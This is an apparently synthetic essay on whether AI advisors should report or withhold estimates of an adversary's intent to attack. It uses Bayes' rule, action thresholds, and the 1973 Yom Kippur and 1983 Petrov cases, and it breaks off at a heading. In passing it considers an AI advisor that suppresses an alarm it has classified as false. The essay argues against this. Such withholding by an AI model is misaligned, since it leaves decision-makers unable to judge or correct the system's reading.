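# Should AI Advisors Report or Withhold Estimates of an Adversary's Intent in a Crisis?

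## Estimating an adversary's intent and acting on the estimate

An intent estimate is a judgement of how likely it is that an adversary has decided to attack or is preparing to. Intelligence services have always made such judgements, mostly in words, and militaries are starting to use AI to help make them. An AI advisor is a system that gives assessments to the analysts, commanders or leaders who make the decision. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, writes that AI already influences how commanders interpret sensor data and assess threats, and that it introduces fabricated outputs and misclassifications. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine-NATO AI built to forecast Russia’s front-line drone attacks from past data*, describes a model that is ready for the Ukrainian army to connect to its own systems. According to Peck (2026), in *Pentagon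 looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, the Pentagon wants AI that can reduce the confusion of missile defence.

Those tools deal with an enemy already at war or a missile already in flight. Estimating whether an adversary will attack, before it has done so, is harder. Suppose a neighbouring state masses troops along a border and calls the movement an exercise. An AI advisor processes satellite images, rail traffic and intercepted messages, and estimates a 4.5% chance of an attack this week. The analyst who receives the figure can pass it to the head of government or withhold it. The figure might frighten the leader into doing something rash, or it might seem too small to matter. Whether the leader should see it depends a good deal on what such a number means and what a leader could sensibly do with it.

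### Capability, intent and the two kinds of warning

Capability is what an adversary's forces could do, given their numbers, positions, fuel and ammunition. Intent is what the adversary's leaders mean to do with those forces. Frank Stech's 1980 study, which the Nautilus Institute's *Political and Military Intention Estimation* introduces, also distinguishes intentions from motives and goals. A government can want a province for decades, and have strong motives for taking it, without intending to attack this month.

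The same capability can support opposite readings of intent. In early 2022 Russia had more than 100,000 troops along Ukraine's border. The United States and Britain warned of an assault, while France thought the build-up was meant to put pressure on Ukraine's president, as The Independent's *France’s military spy chief ‘forced out after failing to predict Ukraine war’* recounts. General Thierry Burkhard, chief of staff of the French armed forces, said afterwards that his services had thought an invasion "would have a monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. *Blinded By Bias* (2025), from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, traces the French error to a failure to understand Putin's political intent. The French argument was reasonable about what a prudent government would do, but it was weak evidence of what Russia's government had decided.

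An old military precept holds that intelligence should assess an adversary's capabilities and not its intentions. That is often sound advice for a field commander. It works less well for a head of government, who has to decide whether to mobilise, negotiate or do nothing, and who cannot prepare for everything that every neighbour is able to do. Capability is also evidence of intent, since states seldom pay for a large build-up with no thought of using it. And capability is not always easier to estimate than intent. *The Russia-Ukraine War*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that analysts foresaw the 2022 attack but badly misjudged Russian and Ukrainian military capacity.

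Still, estimating intent has its own difficulties, because an adversary can hide it, fake it or not yet have formed it. *Strategic Warning*, Grabo's article for American intelligence analysts, gives examples of all three. Large troop deployments and supply movements are hard to conceal, but they often begin weeks or months before an attack. The steps taken in the last days (staff conferences, the issue of ammunition, the final orders) leave few traces. Before its attack of 5 June 1967, Israel also manufactured reassuring evidence. Its defence minister said in public that the country would rely on diplomacy for the present, and several thousand soldiers went on weekend leave. An AI advisor that drew on public statements and leave patterns would have taken in this misleading evidence. War on the Rocks, an online journal of strategy, notes that analysts have often discounted what leaders say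 because leaders face strong incentives to posture, bluff or deceive.

An adversary may not yet have decided what to do. On 3 October 1950 China told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that it would intervene in Korea. Its troops first met UN forces there on 26 October and attacked in strength a month later. Even in retrospect, Grabo could not establish whether Beijing had irrevocably decided to intervene by the time of the warning. If it had not, there was no settled plan to discover, and a probability of attack could only be a forecast of what Beijing would decide.

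Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* argues that political leaders and intelligence services treat different indicators as credible signs of an adversary's intentions, and that leaders often interpret them through their own theories, expectations and needs. So a leader who gets raw evidence instead of an estimate will still form an estimate, often one shaped by those theories, expectations and needs.

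Intelligence services also distinguish warnings by when they come. Strategic warning is notice that an attack is being prepared, and tactical warning is notice that one is already under way, for example because a missile launch has been detected. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, from the US Army War College's press, describes a warning system built on the expectation that strategic warning will lead to tactical warning as the evidence grows clearer by the day. It attributes the system's frequent failures partly to leaders who were pursuing other policies and did not recognise good warnings, as with the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

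Grabo rejects this supposition, arguing that evidence may well thin out just before an attack and that timing is the least reliable thing an analyst can forecast. Of 162 planned attacks in one data set, about 44% were delayed, 5% came early and 51% happened on schedule. In 1945 Japan watched Soviet forces build up in the Far East for seven months and correctly judged that they would be ready to attack at any time after 1 August, but it had no immediate warning of the assault on the night of 8 August. In 1968 American analysts were most alert to an invasion of Czechoslovakia at the start of August. They relaxed when Moscow reached a political agreement, although the forces were still growing, and the invasion came on the 20th.

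A chance of attack, such as the 4.5%, means little without a time window, and there is least historical reason to trust a window like "this week." An advisor could be right that an attack is coming and wrong about the week several times in a row.

### From an alarm to a probability

Evidence seldom clinches the case for a single hypothesis, as Zlotnick, in *Theorem for Prediction*, told CIA analysts. Usually it only makes a surprise attack more or less likely than it was a week ago. Bayes' rule fixes how far the probability should move:

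P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)

The left side is the chance that an attack is coming, given that the system has raised an alarm. P(attack) is the base rate, or how often attacks happen in comparable situations, before accounting for the alarm. P(alarm) is the chance of any alarm, true or false.

Let the base rate be 1 attack in 1,000 weeks. The system catches 95% of real preparations and raises a false alarm in 2% of quiet weeks. Over 100,000 such weeks:

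- 100 weeks contain real preparations, and the system raises an alarm in 95 of them.
- 99,900 weeks are quiet, and the system raises an alarm in 1,998 of them.
- That makes 2,093 alarms, of which 95 are real, or about 4.5%.

Although the system catches 95% of attacks, the figure is low because weeks without an attack outnumber weeks with one by almost a thousand to one, so even a 2% error rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones. An alarm still raises the chance of attack from 0.1% to 4.5%, because it is 47.5 times as likely when an attack is coming as when one is not (95% divided by 2%, known as the likelihood ratio). A week without an alarm lowers the chance to about 1 in 20,000.

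Silence can also suggest that an attack is coming, because a fleet is more likely to go quiet on its way to attack than in port. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which applies a Bayesian model to Pearl Harbor, finds that the Japanese fleet's radio silence in December 1941 carried considerable information and that analysts at the time misread it.

The base rate and the independence of the alarms both deserve suspicion. If attacks come in 1 of every 100 comparable weeks, because troops are already on the border and such weeks are more dangerous than most, the same alarm means a 32% chance of attack. If they come in 1 of every 10,000, it means about 0.5%. Sensor data can't settle which past weeks are comparable. A second alarm with the same error rates would raise the 4.5% estimate to about 69%, provided that its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If both systems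 rely on the same photographs of the same trains, the second alarm adds almost nothing.

The CIA tried using Bayes' rule to estimate intent during a live crisis. In August 1969 several intelligence officers thought that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month. Fisk reports in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* that six senior analysts first put the probability of an attack at 20%, 20%, 25%, 35%, 40% and 85%. Each week in September they gave a new intuitive estimate. They also listed the events that had influenced them, such as the Soviet Union not calling up its reserves, and judged how probable each event would be if war were coming and if it were not. A version of Bayes' rule then turned those judgements into a second estimate for each analyst.

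No attack came. The calculated figure had stayed below the intuitive one throughout for five of the six analysts, and above it for the sixth, who had begun at 85%. This is weak evidence that the method is accurate, since any procedure that lowers estimates will look accurate when no attack comes. Fisk was careful about this and said the benefit was a record of who had believed what and why. One analyst treated Soviet premier Kosygin's September visit to Beijing as irrelevant, while another took it as a strong sign that there would be no war. Before the exercise, analysts who disagreed in this way had mostly accused each other of ignoring facts. The CIA continued this kind of work into the 1970s. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes three years of applying Bayesian inference, along with an adaptation of the Delphi technique for pooling expert opinion, to questions such as the chance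 of a major North Vietnamese offensive in 1974.

### When a small probability is enough

Whether 4.5% is a lot depends on the response. Let p be the probability of attack. Let L be the loss that a response averts if the attack is real, and C the cost of making that response needlessly. Responding brings an expected benefit of p × L and an expected waste of (1 − p) × C. It is worth doing when

pL > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (C + L).

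The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability above which a particular response is worth taking. Only the ratio of C to L matters, so they can be measured in any common unit.

For example, raising the alert means cancelling leave, dispersing aircraft and keeping crews at their posts. A needless alert does 1 unit of harm, and an alert before a real attack prevents 30, so the threshold is 1 ÷ 31, or about 3%. A pre-emptive strike has a much higher threshold. Striking a state that was not going to attack starts a needless war, so C is 10. If the attack was coming anyway, striking first prevents only part of the damage, so L is 1. The threshold is therefore 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%. An estimate of 4.5% is high enough to justify the alert but far too low to justify the strike.

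The conclusion does not depend on precise values of C and L, which nobody knows. At a probability of 4.5%, a response is worthwhile only if L is more than about 21 times C. Many precautions could plausibly meet that test. A first strike would meet it only if it averted more than about 21 times the harm of attacking a country that had no plans to attack, and it is difficult to think of a case in which a leader could honestly believe that.

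Dennis Phua reaches a similar conclusion without a formula in *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Phua's example is the Chinese exercise around Taiwan in May 2024, which could have been signalling, coercion, deterrence or preparation for war. Phua observes that responding often requires less confidence than interpreting. Governments could gather more intelligence or raise readiness while they still disagreed about what Beijing meant. For any response, Phua would ask whether others can see it, whether it is reversible, whether it creates commitments and whether it narrows later options. These questions concern the size of C in the formula. They also expose a gap in the formula, which treats p as fixed even though a visible response may itself provoke the adversary.

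C should also include the harm each needless alarm does by making the next one easier to dismiss. The system in the example raises about one alarm a year, and roughly 21 in 22 are false. A government that goes on alert each time is acting correctly but will look foolish nearly every time. In the winter of 1939–40, Colonel Hans Oster, the deputy chief of German counterintelligence, told the Dutch nearly every date that Hitler set for attacking them. Hitler is said to have postponed the attack 29 times. Grabo relates that in May 1940 the Dutch ignored a correct warning they had received a week ahead and did not even alert their forces.

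In the model from *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, an analyst repeatedly chooses between alerting the decision-maker and waiting for better information, weighing that choice against the lead time a response would need. The probability of any given attack was fairly low at Pearl Harbor, but the consequences were grave enough that this reasoning might still have been valuable to leaders.

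### Calibration and confidence

All of this assumes that a stated probability such as 4.5% is calibrated. Forecasts are calibrated if events given 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The Brier score is a common measure of forecasting accuracy that reflects calibration among other things. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. In Fisk's group, an estimate of 20% for a war that did not happen scores 0.04, and the estimate of 85% scores about 0.72.

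A score on one event is very weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, though, and rare events make the problem worse. In the worked example, someone who states 0.1% every week is perfectly calibrated but never warns anyone. That forecaster's expected Brier score is about 0.00100, while the alarm system, which raises the estimate 45-fold when it sounds an alarm, scores about 0.00096. A buyer comparing the two scores would hardly notice the difference. Experience cannot settle the matter quickly either, because a system that sounds one alarm a year can be expected to produce only one true alarm in about two decades. A model that forecasts drone attacks in an ongoing war can build a track record within weeks, but a model that forecasts the outbreak of wars cannot, at least from the wars of the state that uses it.

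That is one reason to state analytic confidence, the strength of the evidence behind a probability, separately from the probability itself. An advisor might reach 4.5% from well-tested sensors and a long record of similar crises, or from a single intercept and a guessed base rate. A leader should treat these estimates differently, because the second could jump to 40% or drop to nothing by the evening. In *ICD 203*, its directive on analytic standards, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence asks analysts to explain both the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the basis for that judgement. In practice, people mix up the two. A research paper from the National Intelligence University found that guidance on confidence levels put the main weight on source quality, and that senior readers became confused when likelihood and confidence appeared in one sentence.

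### Ways to withhold and ways to report

Withholding means not passing an estimate to the decision-maker, and it can happen at several points. The system may abstain from producing an estimate, perhaps because its designers never tested it on a similar crisis. Abstaining can be honest, as long as the decision-maker knows the system has done so. Otherwise, the decision-maker may take the missing estimate to mean that there is no threat.

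The system may also compute a figure and hide it, without anyone having a sinister motive. For example, a designer who wants a clean screen may have it show a warning only above 50%. The leader then never sees the 4.5%, although it was high enough to justify an alert. Any such cut-off implies a ratio of C to L, which the designer has chosen for the leader, probably without realizing it.

A person can also stop the figure on its way up. In October 1969 the American warning report began to carry a forecast of a major North Vietnamese offensive in northern Laos. The forecast appeared for eight weeks and was then dropped, although the analysts had not changed their minds. Grabo explains that readers had begun to question a prediction that had not come true, and the warning was losing its effect. The forecast returned in mid-January. The gap seems to have done no harm, but only because North Vietnam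 did not attack until mid-February.

An advisor that reports its estimate can give it as a number, a range or a phrase. A number is the easiest to compare with a threshold, but it can suggest more precision than the inputs support. A range shows some of the uncertainty. If the base rate in the example lies anywhere between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 500, the chance of attack lies between about 2% and 9%, and the 3% threshold for an alert falls inside that range. A leader with a day to spare can see from the range that the base rate is worth debating, but one who must decide at once still needs a single best figure. A phrase is quicker to understand, but on the word scale in ODNI's *ICD 203*, 4.5% is "almost no chance" or "remote", neither of which sounds like grounds for an alert.

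The remaining option is to report only the evidence, such as the troop counts, the trains and the alarm, without an estimate. The advisor then doesn't have to claim to know an adversary's mind, but the leader has to supply the base rate. A leader who hears only that the system catches 95% of attacks may well conclude that the chance of an attack is 95%.

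## October 1973: an estimate of "low probability" before an attack

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973, during the fast of Yom Kippur. Military Intelligence, the army branch that produced Israel's only national intelligence estimates, had called war unlikely for months, up to and including the day before. Its director, Major General Eli Zeira, changed his mind only early on the morning of the attack, and then expected it to begin at 6 p.m. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war, along with thousands of Egyptian, Syrian and Iraqi troops, as Gross recounts in *‘Odds of war lower than low’*.

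The government appointed a commission of inquiry under the chief justice, Shimon Agranat. In its interim report, the Agranat Commission (1974) found that the late warning had prevented an orderly call-up of the reserves, on which Israel's defence depended. It mainly blamed Military Intelligence, for persisting in an assumption about Egypt and for promising a timely warning it could not guarantee.

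### The assumption behind the estimate

Israelis came to call the assumption "the conception". It held that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, above all at the main airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Egypt did not have the aircraft, so the assumption implied that neither country would attack.

The first part rested on good information about what Egypt's leaders had once thought. But during 1972 President Anwar Sadat settled on a smaller war, which didn't require long-range bombers. Egypt would cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of the Sinai under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles, and rely on diplomacy to recover the rest. According to Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*, a Mossad source said on the eve of the attack that the plan was for Egyptian troops to advance only about 10 kilometres.

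Some of Israel's leaders distrusted the reasoning. In December 1972 Zeira told them that the chance that Egypt would try to cross the canal was "close to zero" and that opening fire would be illogical. Several ministers objected to relying so much on logic, according to Israel State Archives' *December 1972*, and Prime Minister Golda Meir said of a war, "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might". The following April Zeira argued that Egypt was unlikely to attack in May because it could not win. According to minutes reported by The Jerusalem Post, Meir answered that Israel's neighbours did not always do logical things. She had identified the estimate's main weakness, but she had no alternative estimate.

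### The alarm of spring 1973

The army prepared for war that spring anyway, in a costly programme called Blue-White. Zeira dissented, as QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira’s successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025) recounts. When no attack came, he seemed to be the only one who had stayed calm.

He had been right about the outcome but probably wrong about the cause. According to a 2020 analysis from the BESA Center, an Israeli research institute, Egypt and Syria had intended to attack, and Soviet pressure stopped them. Israeli intelligence instead attributed the outcome to their fear of the Israeli army. When signs of war recurred in September, it called them false alarms. If the BESA account is correct, the spring warning was sound and Egypt then postponed the attack. Grabo's figures suggest that planned attacks are often postponed.

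Even without knowing about the Soviet pressure, Israel's leaders had little reason to trust Zeira's judgement more in the autumn because May had been quiet. Suppose that by "low" he meant a 5% chance of war that month, and that a worried colleague would have said 30%. A month without war was then 95% likely on Zeira's estimate and 70% likely on his colleague's, so the quiet month was only about 1.4 times as likely if Zeira was right as if his colleague was.

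False alarms are usually considered harmful because they lead people to ignore the next warning, as the Dutch did in 1940. In Israel, the spring alarm also raised the standing of the man who had dismissed it. Those who resisted emergency measures in October compared the situation with May and thought it less serious, according to testimony by Colonel Menachem Digli, who headed intelligence collection. By Zeira's account, Ashraf Marwan, the Mossad's best Egyptian source, was known for warning of wars that never came, although Zeira testified that he still considered Marwan's last report highly valuable.

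The Jerusalem Post's *Golda's meltdown* reports that in the same May Roger Merrick, a US State Department analyst, put the chance of war within six months at better than 50-50 without a credible American peace initiative. War came in the fifth month. Readers of his estimate could tell what he expected, by when, and what might prevent it, though one success doesn't show that he was a good forecaster.

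### Explaining the signs away

On 1 October Egypt began a large exercise along the canal, which concealed its preparations for the attack. The Agranat Commission found that the Egyptian and Syrian deployments were unprecedented in size and in their orientation towards the front. Military Intelligence explained the Egyptian deployment as an exercise like earlier ones and the Syrian deployment as defensive. American intelligence also thought the deployments were defensive, according to the Israel State Archives (2014).

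The explanation that Egypt was holding an exercise was plausible, but it should not have reassured anyone. Egypt was about equally likely to announce an exercise whether it was training or hiding an attack, so the announcement should have left the estimated probability of an attack about where it was.

Other signs were hard to explain as part of an exercise. During the night of 4 October, the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. According to minutes reported by Israel National News, Zeira told the General Staff that he did not know why 11 Soviet transport planes had arrived. If such an evacuation is ten times as likely before a war as during an exercise, which seems a modest assumption, it would raise a 5% estimate of the chance of war to about 34%. Zeira admitted that the evacuation troubled him, but he still told the generals that the odds of a coordinated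 attack were "lower than low".

Intelligence officers in the navy and the army's northern command disagreed with the "low probability" estimate. They thought they were watching preparations for war, but their assessments did not reach the political leaders. The Agranat Commission criticised a system in which the cabinet, the defence minister and the chief of staff all received only one evaluation, from a single body.

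Other warnings reached Meir but had little effect. King Hussein of Jordan met her secretly in September, though what he told her is still disputed. According to Brookings, early Israeli press accounts described an explicit warning of a joint attack. Zvi Zamir, then head of the Mossad, complained decades later that Meir's military secretary had held one of his warnings for 10 hours before giving it to her.

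### The listening devices

The most serious case of withholding involved Israel's "special means of collection", secret devices for eavesdropping on Egyptian communications. Drawing on the writer Howard Blum, Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* describes them as battery-powered devices attached to buried phone and cable lines. In May they had helped show that an Egyptian exercise was only an exercise. Senior officials came to see them as an insurance policy that would give at least 48 hours' notice of war.

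Only Zeira could order the use of the special devices. Digli testified that he asked two or three times a day from Sunday to Thursday in the last week, and that Zeira refused. Zeira had some reason to refuse, since the batteries were short-lived and Egypt had found some other Israeli equipment that summer. He told the commission that he would turn the devices on in "a situation of uncertainty" and that for most of the week he had no doubt he was watching an exercise. This testimony appears in Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show*.

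Zeira's superiors thought the devices were on. Defence Minister Moshe Dayan testified that he had been certain of it. The chief of staff, Lieutenant General David Elazar, said he learned only after the war that they had not been on. On Friday 5 October Dayan asked Zeira whether there was anything unusual in the chatter on the Egyptian lines, and Zeira replied, "Totally quiet." Zeira later maintained that he had not been referring to the devices.

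Historians and veterans still argue about two points:

- **Whether the devices ran at all before the last hours.** Zeira said he had a document showing that they ran for more than nine hours from Thursday night and picked up nothing of value. The historian Yigal Kipnis accepts this. Yossi Langotsky, who commanded the unit responsible for operating them, called it a mere technical check.
- **Whether they could have given a warning.** Kipnis says Egypt passed the final orders by hand in paper envelopes. The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War* gives some support to this view, since officers who knew nothing on 4 October could not have talked about it. Uri Naaman, then a young intelligence lieutenant, said the devices did confirm preparations for war once they were fully on.

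In *The “Special Means of Collection”*, Bar-Joseph (2013) sees the confusion over whether the devices were working as the missing part of the explanation for why Israel failed to mobilise despite having abundant information. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2014), he believes that Zeira deliberately misled his superiors, but calls Zeira's motives a mystery that may never be fully solved.

The damage to the leaders' judgement does not depend on how good the devices were. Suppose that Dayan privately thought war 20% likely, and believed that working devices would detect preparations four times out of five and never raise a false alarm. When he heard that they were quiet, he should have lowered his estimate to about 5%. If he had known that they were off, he would have lacked only the information they could provide, and should have kept his estimate at 20%. The leaders took the silence for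 a negative result, which pushed their estimates in the wrong direction.

The promise of 48 hours' notice did further harm because an army certain of notice has no reason to pay for an early call-up, however worrying the border looks. The Agranat Commission found that the army had relied on the promise so completely that it had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with its regular forces alone.

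### What "low" left out

Zeira gave his estimate in words rather than as a number. According to ynetnews, Elazar testified that in army usage "slim chances" meant "will not happen". Yet Elazar himself thought the probability was low but higher than at any time since 1967. Two men could therefore accept the same word while one ruled out war and the other thought it was becoming more likely. If they had exchanged numbers, say 1% and 15%, they would at least have noticed that they disagreed.

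The phrase also left out its main premise, that Egypt was still waiting for aircraft. If the premise had been stated, readers could have asked how recent the evidence for it was. The estimate didn't specify what would overturn it, either. *Behavior Over Mind*, from the Jerusalem security institute JISS, recommends that every assessment state clearly what would disconfirm it. If an estimate written on 1 October had named a sudden departure of Soviet families as disconfirming evidence, "low" would no longer have held by Friday morning, although that sign is easier to identify in hindsight.

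Marwan met Zamir in London on the night of 5 October and gave a far more specific estimate, a 99% chance of an attack the next day. He left 1% for the possibility that Sadat would change his mind. He also suggested that Israel might prevent the war by publicising the plan.

Stating his estimate as a number would have made Zeira's confidence easier to challenge, but it would not have made him a better analyst, which would have mattered more. He had already put the chance of a canal crossing at "close to zero", and he might well have written 1% in October.

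### What 10% or 20% would have justified

By the action threshold, a 10% chance of attack justifies a response if the harm it would prevent in an attack is more than nine times the harm it would do if no attack came. At 20%, it need only be more than four times as great. A needless call-up would have taken reservists from their jobs and might have alarmed Egypt and Syria. The late call-up left thin regular forces facing two armies, and by the second day Syrian troops had nearly reached the Jordan bridges. Even a 10% chance would probably have justified a partial call-up that week, and a 20% chance would probably have justified a large one.

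The Agranat Commission reached much the same view without a formula. It held that Elazar should have recommended partial mobilisation at the start of the week and extensive mobilisation by Friday morning, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. The period the estimate covers matters, because a country can't keep its reserves in uniform all year over a 10% chance of war at some point that year. Turning on the listening devices was a smaller burden still, and by Zeira's own criterion of uncertainty, an honest estimate of 10% should have been enough to justify it.

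Neither figure would have justified a pre-emptive strike. Meir rejected one on Saturday morning despite Marwan's 99% figure, because she feared losing American support if Israel fired first. Israel would have faced that risk even if the attack was certain. At the same meeting, Elazar wanted a large mobilisation and Dayan a smaller one. The Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* records that Meir sided with Elazar, reasoning that Israel should be in the best possible position if war came.

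A better estimate might still have changed less than this arithmetic implies. On Friday Elazar put the regular army on high alert despite the low estimate. According to INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, he and Dayan then underestimated the risk that those forces would struggle to hold until the reserves arrived. That was a mistake about the consequences of an attack, and a higher probability would not have corrected it. Kipnis (2023), in *The October 1973 War*, calls the war a failure of political analysis. He has argued that Dayan and Meir expected Egypt to wait for another round of diplomacy, and did not want a war weeks before an election. If he is right, "low" was partly what they wanted to hear. But it also helped them justify waiting, and an honest 20% would have made that harder.

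### The attack of 7 October 2023

Fifty years and a day later, Hamas attacked from Gaza. Israel had obtained a detailed Hamas plan for an offensive well beforehand, but analysts judged it aspirational and still saw Hamas as deterred and mainly concerned with governing. According to JISS's summary, the army and the Shin Bet security service each acknowledged in findings published in 2025 that they had underestimated Hamas's capabilities and misjudged its intentions. As in 1973, a belief about intent determined how analysts read the evidence of preparation.

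The official record is much thinner than for 1973 because these bodies were investigating themselves. Helm (2026) reports in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* that Israel still had no state commission of inquiry on the third anniversary. The Irish Times' *Netanyahu faces fresh scrutiny over pre-October 7th warnings* (2026) describes new reports about warnings that preceded the attack. Any account of who withheld what from whom is therefore provisional.

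Some Israelis blame technology. Roni Numa, a reserve general who investigated the failures, says reliance on it caused a real-time intelligence disaster, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, finds too much confidence in technology and too little understanding of the enemy's culture in both attacks. These criticisms are a reason to make sure leaders know which of their systems are working and what those systems can detect. They don't show how well an AI advisor would estimate intent, because neither case includes a machine's estimate to compare with the human one. An advisor trained on Military Intelligence's reports from 1968 to 1973 might have weighed the Soviet evacuation properly, or it might have learned the conception from those reports.

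## September 1983: the Soviet satellite alarm and Stanislav Petrov

Ten years after Israel's analysts missed a real attack, a Soviet computer falsely reported one. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the bunker that controlled the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites received a signal that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and relations with Washington were very bad. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false.

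The best evidence suggests that the alarm reached Petrov's superiors and that he added an interpretation. Popular accounts often credit him instead with saving the world by keeping the warning from them.

### How sunlight became five missiles

The satellites, called Oko ("eye"), carried infrared telescopes to detect the hot exhaust of rising missiles. Soviet radars could detect warheads only once they came over the horizon, which left leaders perhaps 15 minutes to act. The satellites could extend that to about 30 minutes, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). The satellites viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, near the edge of the Earth's disc. From that angle, a missile would stand out against black space, and sunlight reflected by clouds would pass through so much atmosphere that most of it would be absorbed.

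That night the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 km up, and a line from it through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have continued to the sun. Forden and colleagues think that high clouds above the base, with little air over them to absorb the light, reflected sunlight toward the satellite, which is possible only near an equinox. In their account, the computer counted one launch after another as different clouds caught the light. This explanation is partly a guess, but it fits the reported finding of the Soviet investigation, which *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes as a software error in difficult lighting.

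Oko had been on combat duty only since 1982, and its record was poor. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, counts 13 launches between 1972 and 1979, of which only seven produced a satellite that worked for more than 100 days. The early satellites also carried explosive charges that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground, and these charges destroyed 11 of 31 satellites.

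Petrov described the night in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*. The siren sounded, a red screen showed the word "launch", and the system rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". A minute later the siren went off again. After the fifth reported launch, the computer changed its alert to "missile strike". The signal had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, which made him more suspicious because he doubted that a real target could have passed them all under those conditions.

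Petrov was right to be wary of the rating. As far as anyone has described them, the checks all used data from one satellite, so a reflection that passed the first check could pass many of the others. The same sun and bank of clouds produced all five apparent launches, so they were not independent evidence, but the computer still raised the alert level. The "highest" rating could at most describe how closely the signal resembled a missile's, without regard to the base rate.

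### What Petrov told his superiors

The crew checked the equipment and the software and found no malfunction. Operators also looked directly at the satellite's picture and saw no launch. Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. The BBC article first says that he decided not to report the alarm, but later says that he telephoned army headquarters to report a system malfunction. Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action", though they think the General Staff may have received the warnings automatically, since its officers seem to have been calling him for more information.

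The other accounts are clearer. According to a 2004 interview carried by the Sun Journal, Petrov called his superiors and firmly reported a false alarm. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, drawing on his interview with the journalist David Hoffman, adds that an alert had already gone automatically to the General Staff and that he decided in under five minutes. Podvig, who uses Hoffman's work and Russian military histories, concludes that the alarm went automatically to the early-warning army's command centre and apparently on to the General Staff, and that Petrov's assessment followed the same route.

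These accounts mostly fit together if the message Petrov declined to send was a confirmation. He hesitated for a few minutes, then gave his superiors his interpretation of an alarm they could already see. He did not suppress the alarm, so he is a poor precedent for an AI advisor that suppresses a satellite alarm because it has classified it as false.

Petrov did not tell his superiors how unsure he was. They heard a firm report of a false alarm, but he told the 2004 interviewer that he was "not even close to 100 percent" sure, and in 2013 he put the odds at 50-50. An officer who hears "false alarm" will probably do less than one who hears "I think it's false, but I may well be wrong", and if Petrov had been mistaken, his apparent certainty would have lost them some of their 30 minutes. His superiors later gave other officers with doubts little encouragement by reprimanding him for failing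 to fill in his logbook during the alarm, when he had a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other.

Petrov's main reason for judging the alarm false was that the United States would start a nuclear war with hundreds of missiles, not five. Like the Israeli "conception" of 1973, this reasoning relied on an assumption about what a sensible enemy would do. A large attack could begin with a small launch if the first warhead exploded at high altitude and blinded the Soviet radars. But Petrov's assumption was easier to test than Israel's, because he could check the satellite picture and the radars would provide a further test within about 15 minutes.

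### The odds of a real strike

Petrov's judgement can be written as a calculation with Bayes' rule. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that when an alarm sounds, the odds that it comes from a real strike and not a fault are 1 to 100,000, before anyone considers what is on the screen. Suppose also that a five-missile signal is ten times likelier under a real strike than under a fault. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives

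1/100,000 × 10 = 1/10,000.

If radar then confirmed the missiles, with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the odds would become

1/10,000 × 1,000 = 1/10,

which is a probability of 1 in 11, or about 9%. Even with two different kinds of sensor in agreement, a false alarm would still be ten times likelier than an attack.

That result depends heavily on the prior odds. Some evidence suggests they should be low. The American warning centres held more than 3,000 conferences about possible missile events in 1979 and 1980, none of them about a real attack. But that record is too short to show whether the odds were 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000, and a leader who already feared a surprise attack, as Soviet leaders did that autumn, might have started from 1 in 100 or so. The table shows the results for both low prior odds and the fearful leader's odds. Its last column assumes that the radars would miss five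 real missiles one time in ten, because the Soviet military required its system to detect massive attacks, not isolated launches.

| Prior odds of a real strike | After the satellite signal | If radar confirms | If radar sees nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100,000 | 0.01% | 9% | 0.001% |
| 1 to 100 | 9% | 99% | 1% |

The evidence is the same in both rows, so an AI advisor that reported "99%" without its base rate would make its high initial estimate of the risk look like a sensor finding. If radar detects nothing, even the frightened leader's estimate falls to 1%.

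However, the radars could not have helped Petrov when he made his decision. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* mentions that ground radar showed nothing unusual, but real missiles would still have been below the horizon less than five minutes after launch, so the radar screen would have been empty whether or not the alarm was real. He had to wait for reassurance, for about 15 minutes according to one interview and 23 according to the other.

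By Petrov's own reasoning, a real American strike would almost always involve hundreds of missiles, so a fault is more likely than a strike to produce a display of five. With a likelihood ratio of 1/10 instead of 10, the odds of a strike fall to 1 in a million, and radar confirmation would raise them only to 1 in 1,000. All of these estimates are far below the 50-50 he gave in 2013. With a likelihood ratio of 10, he would have needed prior odds of 1 to 10 to reach even odds. He may have meant 50-50 as a description of how the night felt.

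### How close the alarm came to a launch

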